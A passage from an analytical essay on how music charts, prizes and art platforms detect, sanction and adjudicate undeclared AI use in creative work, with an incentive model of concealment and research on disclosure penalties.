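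Faking a whole picture and faking only its sky could both break a contest's rules, but they would affect a photographer's reputation very differently. Tokina could have reduced the harm by naming the violation. Because it didn't, people who believe either version can treat the disqualification as confirmation.

It is better to ask for original files privately, before naming anyone. An entrant who can't supply them may then lose a place without a public argument, so the Harbour Prize can accept weaker evidence before the award than after it. Nikon's contest had 347 entrants, but Nikon needed to check only the few whose films were about to win. It could also have shown the leading film to a PCD specialist. Hirst said he knew immediately that something was wrong, while even a judge who is an imaging expert might never have seen these cells.

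Early checks also make it easier to replace a work. Nikon had a ranked list, so it could move everyone up, as the Indie Game Awards did after withdrawing prizes from *Clair Obscur*. But Nikon's new winner missed the weeks of worldwide coverage that had gone to Xu's film. A chart has less time for private checks because it publishes a new ranking every week, although IFPI Sweden did exclude Jacub's song before it appeared on the official chart.

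### What ARIA can take back

ARIA has more sanctions to choose from than most contests. If it finds a recording ineligible, it can exclude the recording from its survey or remove it from future or past charts. It can also adjust chart positions, withdraw gold or platinum accreditation, publish a correction and ask for the return of a number-one award.

The code gives no time limit for retrospective removal. For ordinary mistakes, ARIA isn't obliged to recalculate a chart unless somebody reports the problem by midday on the day after publication. The longer period makes sense for AI because evidence about how someone made a recording may take months to emerge. But changing an old chart can't fully repair the damage. If ARIA removes a number one a year later, the runner-up moves up in the records but has missed the radio play that a number one would have brought at the time.

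ARIA can choose which sanctions to use, and it should match them to what went wrong. A producer who honestly misread the rule on AI drums might lose future chart places but keep past ones, while somebody who lied about the singer should lose both. The code does not distinguish between honest mistakes and lies when it deals with ineligible recordings.

### From the charts department to the board

A record company that disagrees with ARIA's charts department can take the dispute further. The code sets out these steps:

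1. An ARIA executive from outside the charts department acts as facilitator. This person collects both sides' positions and adds a recommendation.
2. The facilitator sends the material to the Chart & Marketing Committee, with a copy to the company. If possible, the facilitator reduces the dispute to questions that members can answer yes or no.
3. Committee members normally have up to 48 hours to reply. The majority decides, and anyone who doesn't reply in time counts as accepting the recommendation.
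4. The committee's view goes to ARIA's board, which makes the final decision by majority vote.

Counting silence as agreement gives the facilitator a lot of influence. On a committee of 12, seven members would have to vote against the facilitator's recommendation to defeat it. If ten members didn't reply and the other two objected, it would pass by ten to two. This helps a weekly chart settle disputes quickly, but a musician could lose mostly because committee members didn't read an email.

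Yes-or-no questions also work well for some disputes, such as whether a person sang the lead vocal. But if members vote on whether a recording is "substantially human made", they will each apply a different standard, and a musician who loses the vote won't know which standard decided it.

ARIA has also left unclear who can contest an exclusion. It announced in August that "artists and their representatives" could do so and provide evidence, but the dispute clause in the code mentions only companies and others that supply recordings or sales data. An independent artist who registers a song with ARIA directly should qualify as a supplier. But a singer whose label won't appeal because it doesn't want to share its studio files has no clear right to appeal alone.

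### Whether an industry board can be impartial

The people who decide these appeals mostly work for companies that compete for chart places. In a list of ARIA committees from late 2024, six of the 12 members of the Chart & Marketing Committee and six of the nine board directors came from Universal, Sony or Warner. The membership may have changed. Music Business Worldwide reported in August 2026 that the board includes representatives of independent labels and artists.

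ARIA's rules on conflicts of interest are meant to stop companies from favouring their own records. Committee members can state their company's position in a dispute it brought, but they can't help decide it. A director whose company is affiliated with the disputed recording must stay out of the discussion. But neither rule covers a company whose song would move up if ARIA removed the disputed one. Suppose an independent producer is at number one and a Sony act is at number two. Sony's representatives could vote on whether the producer used too much AI, and a decision against him would move Sony's act to number one.

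This doesn't show that they would vote dishonestly. They know how people make records, which an outside judge might have to learn in two days, and a label that agreed to a careless exclusion could later see the same reasoning used against its own artists. The system worked reasonably well for questions about T-shirts and ticket bundles because every label sold them and wanted rules it could accept. With AI, however, labels share an interest in keeping out music made by people who don't need a label, a studio or a session band, so rivalry between labels protects an excluded producer less.

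ARIA could fix much of this cheaply. The committee can already consult independent experts about the charts' accuracy under the code, so it could ask an outside audio engineer to examine the session files. ARIA could also exclude companies whose songs rank directly below a disputed song from the vote, and let a retired judge or solicitor hear the final appeal. The board's role is partly new, as the passage on administration in ARIA's September 2025 code did not include the sentence that now gives the board the final decision on disputes.

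Nikon's process was weak in a different way, because it consulted members of the panel that had chosen Xu's film, and they had some reason to defend their choice. The company reversed the result anyway, but it could have included in the review one or two of the former judges who had already questioned the film in public. Nikon also sells microscopes to the scientists who were complaining, and may have taken them more seriously for that reason than it would have taken an unknown photographer, although there is no direct evidence of that.

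### False accusations and what cleared people

An accused person is often in a worse position than the scientists who complained to Nikon. In December 2022 the moderators of r/Art, a large forum on Reddit, banned the illustrator Ben Moran under their rule against AI art. Moran offered to show how the disputed picture had developed. A moderator replied that the picture looked so much like AI work that it didn't matter whether Moran had painted it, and suggested finding another style. The moderator was in effect applying a rule about how pictures look rather than how they are made, so evidence of Moran's process could not change the decision.

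In 2023 a photography shop in Sydney disqualified Suzi Dougherty's picture of her son posing beside two mannequins because the judges suspected AI. She had taken it on her phone at a fashion exhibition. After she came forward, the shop accepted that the photograph was real. The judges could have avoided the mistake by first asking her where she took it.

Writers have had more success with drafts, which helped clear the Commonwealth prize's regional winners in 2026. Those writers kept their awards, but people who are sure they can recognise a chatbot's style may keep repeating the accusation. An organiser that clears someone should therefore describe the evidence, at least in general terms, and publish the result as prominently as it announced any inquiry.

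Examples of cleared musicians are harder to find. Charts have had AI rules for only a short time, and confidentiality may hide some cases. ARIA keeps disputes secret, which protects a singer who hasn't been publicly accused but can harm one already accused in the press, because being cleared does little for their reputation if nobody hears about it. ARIA can authorise disclosure, and should normally do so when a cleared artist asks.

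Frequent accusations also affect people other than the accused. Harris, in *Owl photo dethroned from wildlife comp amid backlash*, blames "GenAI paranoia" for ruining photography contests and says that wondering whether a picture is AI can spoil the experience of looking at it. Organisers can't prevent that entirely, but if they routinely check winners' original files and announce that they have done so, viewers have less reason to investigate pictures themselves.

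### What to publish during an inquiry

An organiser can correct misleading information before it reaches a verdict. Mill and colleagues asked Nikon to remove the phrase "from a child" immediately and to label the rendered parts while the review continued. Doctors diagnose PCD partly by watching how cilia move, so the film could mislead students and patients whether or not Xu had broken a contest rule. By Xu's own account, a note that parts of the image were reconstructed would have been accurate.

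The letter also asked Nikon to release the original recording, the methods and the reasons for its decision. This was reasonable for a film that newspapers had presented as medical evidence. It would be excessive for most art, because a novelist's drafts may include material about real people and a singer's rejected takes may be embarrassing. The Harbour Prize could publicly state in one sentence that its panel compared six dated drafts with the finished story, without showing the drafts to anyone else.

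### Stopping the contest

Some organisers drop a prize because checking entries is too much trouble. The novelist Mark Lawrence runs a competition for self-published fantasy novels, which used to include a prize for the best cover. The rules banned AI art, but in 2023 the winning cover came under suspicion. The artist denied using AI, but readers examined the picture and found that it included material from the image generator Midjourney. Lawrence ended the cover contest and kept the competition for books.

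A volunteer might understandably end the cover prize, since it was a sideline and policing it meant learning to examine image files and settling angry arguments among readers. But illustrators who had painted their covers by hand lost a chance of recognition because of one entry. *Clarkesworld* faced a similar choice in 2023 and closed submissions for only a month, though it had more reason to reopen because the magazine could not exist without them. A small contest could first ask its few finalists for working files or a short video call, which would take an evening or two and allow the prize to continue.

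## How the rules change what creators do

Organisers rarely investigate a work as closely as Nikon eventually examined its winning film, so most artists who use AI decide what to declare without anyone checking. Their decision depends partly on what they would lose by being honest and how likely they are to be caught. AI rules also affect people who never use AI. Some now record themselves working or avoid changing their style.

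### When concealment pays

Suppose a chart or prize excludes AI-generated work, and eligibility is worth *V* to an artist whose work breaks the rule. The artist gets nothing by declaring the AI, and gets *V* by hiding it unless somebody exposes them. An exposed artist loses *V* and a further *S*, which covers things such as cancelled bookings, departing fans and a ban from future contests. If the chance of exposure is *p*, hiding the AI is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pS* on average, which is more than zero when *p* is below *V*/(*V* + *S*).

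If *V* is $10,000 and *S* is $40,000, concealment pays when the chance of exposure is below 20%. The table changes only *S*.

| Artist | *V* | *S* | Concealment pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Working musician | $10,000 | $40,000 | 20% |
| Anonymous uploader | $10,000 | $500 | 95% |
| Famous singer | $10,000 | $990,000 | 1% |

An anonymous uploader has little to lose because they can start again under another name, as Michael Smith did when he credited songs to invented artists. A famous singer has tours, sponsors and a back catalogue that depend on one name. The same rule may therefore stop the singer from hiding a single AI backing vocal while hardly affecting someone who uploads whole generated albums.

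Only a near certainty of being caught would deter the uploader. Automatic screening might create that for fully generated tracks from known generators, but investigating only after a complaint could not.

A platform can also increase *S*. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large marketplace for stock images in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. If the marketplace catches an artist lying about AI, it suspends the account and removes all of the artist's images. All images sell at the same price, so an artist gains little by mislabelling one. Suppose a photographer's catalogue earns $3,000 a year, and passing off one AI picture as a photograph would bring in an extra $12. Risking a year's income for that makes sense only if the chance of being caught is below 0.4%. The threat is much weaker against someone who opens a new, empty account.

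The model leaves out conscience, which presumably keeps many people honest when they could easily lie. It also assumes that artists know their chance of being caught, when most can only guess.

### What readers and clients do when they learn about AI

If a rule allows AI, an artist can admit using it and remain eligible. But audiences may think less of the work or the artist.

In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), Raj, Berg and Seamans asked 1,383 Americans to rate short pieces by ChatGPT on a seven-point scale. They told some readers that ChatGPT had written the piece and others that "an author" had. This made no significant difference to the ratings, whether the piece was factual or fictional. In a second experiment, 1,342 people read poems by ChatGPT, and those who knew ChatGPT had written them gave lower ratings for creativity, quality and enjoyment. The differences were small, at 0.14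 to 0.18 of a standard deviation, and came mostly from poems in the first person, perhaps because readers objected to a machine writing about regrets as if it had them.

The three researchers found a more consistent penalty when they ran more experiments. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped a person write it. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to Particle.news' *Studies Find AI Matches Average Creativity but Trails Top Humans*, and the researchers found no reliable way to prevent the drop. Figures in Novamag's *The authenticity penalty* imply that readers' belief that the work was less authentic accounts for about nine-tenths of the effect.

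A 6.2% drop could decide a close contest. A story that would have scored 6.0 out of 7 would get about 5.6 and lose to one that scored 5.8. Prize judges may react differently from ordinary readers, though, and some would no doubt be harsher.

The penalty also depends on what the AI did. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024), people rated articles with or without an explanation of how the authors had used AI. Disclosure lowered ratings most when AI had generated new content. A writer who used AI only to polish sentences should therefore lose less by disclosing it, but only if the label is detailed enough to show readers that AI did only that.

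Admitting AI use can also damage trust in the person. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested this on tasks ranging from workplace communication to art, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Datbot's *AI transparency with customers* reports that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers admitted using AI, and that investors trusted an advertiser 18% less. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so requiring everyone to disclose would not prevent the loss of trust. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves.

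It is unclear whether these penalties will last. In the 2023 experiments, people who knew AI tools well marked down first-person poems less, which suggests that familiarity might reduce the penalties. But familiarity has not made listeners keener on AI music so far. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports a Luminate survey in which net interest in AI use in music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025.

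### Music and games

Results for music depend more on the genre. In *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) found that listeners preferred AI-generated songs to human-made ones. But once listeners knew that AI had made a song, they were less likely to want to hear it again and would pay less for it. Pop listeners accounted for most of this change. In an earlier experiment using only electronic dance music, the same researchers found no such drop. The two experiments had 1,248 and 425 German-speaking participants, according to their working paper, *When Music is Made by AI*. Fans of electronic music may care less about how much of a track a machine made.

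If a platform wrongly labels a human musician's work as AI-generated, the musician could lose listeners' interest as well as a place on a playlist. Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes played people eight instrumental pieces, four by human composers and four by AI, with labels that were sometimes wrong. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports that listeners imagined fewer and less engaging stories when the label named AI as the composer, even if a person had written the music.

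Other experiments suggest that the penalty is sometimes small or absent. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) found almost identical average ratings for music labelled as AI-generated (2.87) and music with no label (2.89). Music labelled as coming from soundtracks scored 3.15, so listeners may have been rewarding a human credit more than they were punishing AI. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, a study of 654 readers, Abel and Johnson found that readers rated a story lower when it was labelled as AI-generated, but spent as long reading it and offered to pay as much to finish it.

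Data from the games shop Steam point to a much larger loss. The analytics company Game Oracle examined nearly 10,000 games released between January and October 2025. Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less* reports that those with an AI disclosure averaged four reviews in their first month, compared with seven for the others. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds AI stigma on Steam* reports the company's estimate that AI can reduce a game's reviews by around 53%, after allowing for differences such as genre and the developer's experience. The loss was largest for games that would otherwise have done well, and there was none for low-quality games.

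The estimate uses reviews as a rough guide to sales and does not come from an experiment. A studio that is short of time may use AI and also release a worse game, which could sell poorly with or without a disclosure. *AI in Games*, the company's own account, lists the factors it assumes affect both AI use and sales, and the estimate depends on that list being complete.

### Why a permitted use may still go undeclared

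The model can cover these cases if *V* instead stands for what a creator loses by being honest. Concealment then benefits the creator when the chance of exposure is less than that loss divided by the loss from exposure.

If the rule allows AI, exposure still costs the working musician $50,000 in total. If declaring AI use reduces the $10,000 by 6.2%, the musician loses $620, and concealment pays only when the chance of exposure is below 1.2%. If the reduction is 53%, as Game Oracle's estimate would suggest for a game, that threshold rises to about 11%. Both thresholds are below the 20% that applies under a ban, so a rule that allows AI and punishes false declarations gives artists less reason to lie than a ban with the same penalty.

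However, the penalty for lying has to be large to deter people. Suppose a designer would lose $2,000 of work by admitting AI use and $2,500 if a client found out. The designer would lose less on average by hiding it, unless the chance of exposure was at least 80%. Public disapproval alone may not be enough to make people honest, even though they lose more trust when somebody else exposes them than when they admit it.

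This may help explain some of the denials SubmitHub recorded. Audiences might punish AI use less if they often saw good work by people who admitted using it, but the people who make such work have the most to lose by being the first to admit it.

### Human artists after AI work arrives

The image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied is one of the few places where researchers can measure how AI work affects human artists' sales. In December 2022 the marketplace announced that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labelled them. But it kept AI out of markets for pictures of real brands, such as Starbucks, mainly because of copyright worries. Goldberg and Lam compared these branded markets with the ones that AI could enter. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg 2026) gives the latest estimates.

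| Change after the marketplace allowed AI images | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

The marketplace and its buyers did well, but artists who worked without AI sold much less as a group. Their total sales fell by about the same proportion as their numbers, so average sales per remaining artist barely changed. But the artists who left seem to have been the weaker ones, which should have raised the average, so those who stayed probably sold less than before. Because prices were fixed, they couldn't charge more to compensate. Many of them moved into niches.

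Every AI image had to carry a label, so the study cannot show whether human artists would have done worse without labels. Pictures of people offer a clue, because the marketplace requires a signed release from anyone who appears in one. Fewer human artists left the markets for these pictures, according to Goldberg and Lam's 2025 estimates. A release may work a little like proof of origin, since a photographer can easily get one from a real model.

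*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found a smaller decline on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, after the company behind NovelAI released an image generator in October 2022. The study compared illustrators with comic artists, who faced less competition because the generator could not easily draw the same character twice. AI-generated work soon made up about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of comics. Illustrators who did not use AI reduced their uploads by 10.1%, and those with links to commercial sites reduced theirs by 14.3%.

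Their pictures also attracted fewer bookmarks, which matter because illustrators try to turn viewers into paying subscribers. The illustrators most exposed to AI began to avoid tags common on AI pictures and drew characters from a wider range of series. Kim and colleagues measured uploads and attention rather than income, so the effect on earnings is less certain.

Artists respond to what a platform seems to intend as well as to competition. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* compares two Chinese art platforms, Lofter, which launched an image generator, and Graffiti Kingdom, which banned AI art. Activity on Lofter fell by more than 15% and stayed down for at least six months, although Lofter withdrew the tool within a month, according to the Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026). Some of Lofter's artists may have posted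 their pictures elsewhere instead, since those who used several platforms cut back more. Activity on Graffiti Kingdom rose after the ban, but only for about two months. A ban may reassure artists without making them produce more in the long run.

All of these figures come from images. The best-known numbers for musicians' income are forecasts. CISAC, which estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028, also expects AI to generate 60% of library music by then, according to The AI Musicpreneur's *Stanford* (2026). Library music is the background music that companies license for adverts and videos. The image marketplace makes a large shift in library music plausible, because buyers of images and library music mainly want something that suits the job, but it is much weaker evidence about singers whose fans know their names.

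Several of these forecasts, including GEMA and SACEM's *Market Development of AI in the Music Sector*, come from songwriters' societies, which have an interest in showing that AI threatens their members. The forecasts could still be right, but a gatekeeper shouldn't treat predicted losses as losses that have already happened.

### Moving AI out of sight

Creators can often keep using AI by moving it to parts of the work that the rules don't cover. In January 2026 Steam clarified that developers need to disclose generated content only if it "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", according to Winsome Marketing's *Steam Updated Its AI Disclosure for Gamers*. They don't have to disclose coding assistants or other behind-the-scenes tools. *Use AI to Build Your Game*, by recognizingpatterns, describes a studio, Dragon Snacks Games, that used AI where no player would see it.

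This exemption makes sense if the aim is to inform buyers, because few players care who wrote the program that compresses the sound files, but it doesn't help programmers who lose work to AI.

Studios that disclose more about their AI use than they need to can face a backlash. The makers of a *Tomb Raider* remake said on Steam that AI tools had supported early exploration and temporary material during development. The reaction was angry enough to make the headline of Techdirt's *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* (2026). Another studio in the same position might reasonably decide to say nothing, or to stop using a tool that saved its artists some tedious work.

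In music, the obvious way to adapt is to use AI for writing songs instead of singing them. A producer with an AI-generated song can hire a singer and a few players to re-record it, and the new version would probably be eligible for ARIA's charts. If the session costs $1,000, the rule works like a $1,000 entry fee that goes to the performers, not to songwriters who lose work to chatbots.

### Records, caution and drawing in public

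Chinese illustrators who work on commission have developed a way to settle accusations of using AI. For *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who had taken part in an "AI duidu", or livestreamed drawing bet. The accused artist draws a new picture on camera, often on a subject that the accuser reveals only after the stream starts. Experienced artists and buyers then vote on whether the artist used AI for the disputed picture. Each side usually stakes two or three times the price of the commission, and an intermediary holds the money.

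According to one participant, the first of these tests had no stakes. People added money because suspects could disappear and because a wrongly accused artist deserved compensation. The stake gives even an anonymous artist something to lose. With a $300 stake on a $100 commission, an artist who hides AI use can expect to profit only if the chance of exposure is below 25%, whereas without the stake it was profitable at almost any chance of exposure. But the stake works only if the artist agrees to the bet, and one participant pointed out that a banned artist who can open one new account "can open five".

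The bet tests drawing skill more than honesty. A good illustrator who used AI can redraw the picture and win, while an honest artist may get nervous and draw badly with hundreds of people watching. Accusers won most of the bets, perhaps because people rarely challenged artists whose work had no visible problems. Only three of the people interviewed had been accused, and one of them went to the police about online abuse.

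Honest artists have changed how they work because of accusations of using AI. Participants described keeping sketches, project files and recordings in case somebody challenged them. Shen and colleagues suggest that artists may also avoid experimenting, because a sudden change of style looks suspicious. Some artists avoided correcting lines during livestreams, although illustrators routinely make such corrections.

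False accusations also make the rule a weaker deterrent. Suppose secret AI use carries a 20% chance of exposure for the musician with $50,000 at stake. If honest musicians are never accused, that risk costs an average of $10,000, which is more than the $8,000 worth of work the AI saves. If honest musicians have a 5% chance of being wrongly found to have used AI, secret use adds only 15 percentage points to the risk they already face. The added risk costs an average of $7,500, so secret use becomes financially worthwhile.

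### Paying to be certified human

Some creators would rather prove that their work is human-made than wait to be accused of using AI. Makridis (2026) argues in *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* that if audiences value human-made work, credible proof of its origin becomes economically important. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, offers a "Human Authored" mark that authors can put on a book after declaring that a person wrote it.

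A mark like this has the same weakness as any other declaration, because it relies mainly on the author's word. Its main advantage is that it can make lying riskier. An author who misuses the mark breaks an agreement with the organisation that owns it and angers readers with a clear false statement. This should worry a novelist with a long career more than someone who publishes under a new name every week.

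Certification by a platform isn't necessarily more reliable. The Chinese commission site Mihuashi reviews artists before certifying them, and a participant in Shen and colleagues' study compared the process to a civil-service exam. Other participants had seen suspected AI pictures among certified artists' work. But certified artists have more to lose, since some who lost drawing bets also lost their certification after many users reported them.

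The higher ratings for music with a soundtrack label suggest that a human credit might attract buyers. But if most human authors use a certificate, readers may suspect any book without one. Honest authors would then have to pay for a certificate just to avoid suspicion. If one cost $50, a self-published novelist who earned $200 from a book would lose a quarter of that income, while a bestselling author would lose a tiny fraction.

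### Who gains from each kind of rule

The table shows who is likely to gain from five kinds of rule. "Newcomers" means people without a record deal or regular access to a studio.

| Rule | Established performers | Newcomers | Labels with licensed AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must sing and play | Gain, because they already do | Singers gain; writers who need an AI voice lose | Little advantage from the tools |
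| AI tools must be licensed | Depends on their label's deals | Lose if the tools are expensive or restrict releases | Gain most |
| Creators must supply drafts or session files | Gain if an engineer keeps the files | Lose if nobody told them what to save | Gain, because they can store files for every act |
| AI work stays in with a label | Face more AI competition | Keep their access but may lose some of their audience | Can release AI music openly |
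| Creators can buy certification | Can easily afford it | Pay a larger share of their income | Can easily afford it |

Keeping AI out, for instance through a separate human ranking, may help amateur illustrators more than famous ones. An earlier study of Pixiv, *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), found that AI pictures could not compete with the most successful human work but seemed to do better than human pictures in the middle and lower ranks. Kim and colleagues, however, found the largest drop in uploads among the most prolific 1% of illustrators, who are not necessarily the most popular.

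If newcomers can't perform and use an AI singer instead, a rule that requires a human lead vocal would keep them off the main chart, however good their songs were. A rule that only required an AI label would let them chart, but Game Oracle's figures suggest that disclosure hurts creators most when they would otherwise have succeeded. Being open about AI need not end a career, though, since the AI singer Xania Monet reportedly has a $3 million deal with the music company Hallwood Media.

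Demands for evidence also favour people with staff. A record company can tell its engineers to keep every take, and can ask a lawyer to read ARIA's code before it answers the question about AI. A teenager who records at home has to know the question is coming, buy storage for the files and understand what "AI-assisted" means. If both make the same honest mistake, the teenager is more likely to look like a cheat.

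The licensed-tool test mostly favours the record companies that grant the licences, but it can also favour established singers signed to those companies over independent ones. A signed singer may get access through the label, while an independent singer has to accept whatever terms the service offers the public, including any ban on releasing songs elsewhere.
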